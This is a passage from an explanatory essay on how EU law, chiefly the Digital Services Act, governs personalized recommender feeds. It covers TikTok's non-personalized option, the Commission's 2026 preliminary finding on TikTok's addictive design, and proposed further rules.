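European law lets people opt out of personalization without correcting it topic by topic. Under Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several versions, it must let people switch between them directly.

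Article 27 addresses hidden influence and Article 38 addresses options, but neither requires a platform to let people erase what it has inferred about them or to keep following their instructions.

TikTok announced its own option to turn off personalization in August 2023. With personalization off, the For You page shows videos popular in the user's area and some from accounts they follow (Tubefilter, 2023). Search returns popular results from the user's region in their preferred language, and the Following and Friends feeds become chronological, according to Social Media Today.

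Feeds that aren't personalized also influence people through the rules that select their content. A page of locally popular videos steers everyone towards the same hits, much as Spotify's list of popular podcasts concentrated listening. The experiment on X suggested that leaving a personalized feed does not necessarily undo its earlier effects.

People who use the right also have to give up a great deal at once. Ruth may want the app to use the fact that she likes Korean food and ignore the fact that she worries about her weight, but the right only lets her choose between a feed that uses both and one that uses neither. After a week of videos that don't interest her, she might reasonably go back to the personalized feed, and her return would be weak evidence that she was happy with it.

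It is unclear how many people use these options. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed beforehand, but they were American users of a platform that had put the two feeds side by side. Far fewer people would probably use a setting several menus deep. Kaplan and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use controls over unwanted content, because the controls are hard to use or don't work well. Low use would therefore be weak evidence that people are content with profiling.

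### Enforcement and newer rules

The European Commission supervises very large platforms under the Act and can fine them up to 6 percent of their annual global revenue. One of its most important personalization cases concerns the default feed rather than the alternative. In February 2026, the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system" as an addictive feature, along with infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing.

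The Commission's complaint against TikTok is partly about autonomy. EMARKETER's *EU regulators target TikTok’s ‘addictive’ design, threatening changes to core engagement features* reports that the Commission argued constant new content puts users into "autopilot mode", in which they keep scrolling out of an urge. Users in that state may already have every option and know how the algorithm works, so listing alternatives or explaining the algorithm wouldn't help much. The Commission could require changes to the design itself, such as disabling infinite scroll.

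TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Daher (2026) in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*. The law firm Slaughter and May objects that the Act mentions addictive design only in its recitals, introductory passages with no formal legal force, and that companies ought to know with reasonable certainty what the law requires. This is a fair complaint about the drafting, but the Commission's finding concerns a failure to assess harm to wellbeing, so its case may not depend on the word "addictive".

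Children have somewhat stronger protection. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. This is close to what Trattner wants for everyone. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it judges whether a platform has met its legal duty to protect minors. It has already relied on them in a separate case about the privacy of minors' TikTok accounts, described in *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

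Adults may get similar rights from the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer protection law whose scope includes unfair personalization. The Commission was still preparing it in November 2026. Trattner would like new rules to make explicit exclusions last, let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and require platforms to explain what they will show instead. These rules would help Ruth if she wanted to stop watching weight-loss clips. But if she were glad of the habit, she would probably never open the settings, and the default feed would affect her far more than any control.
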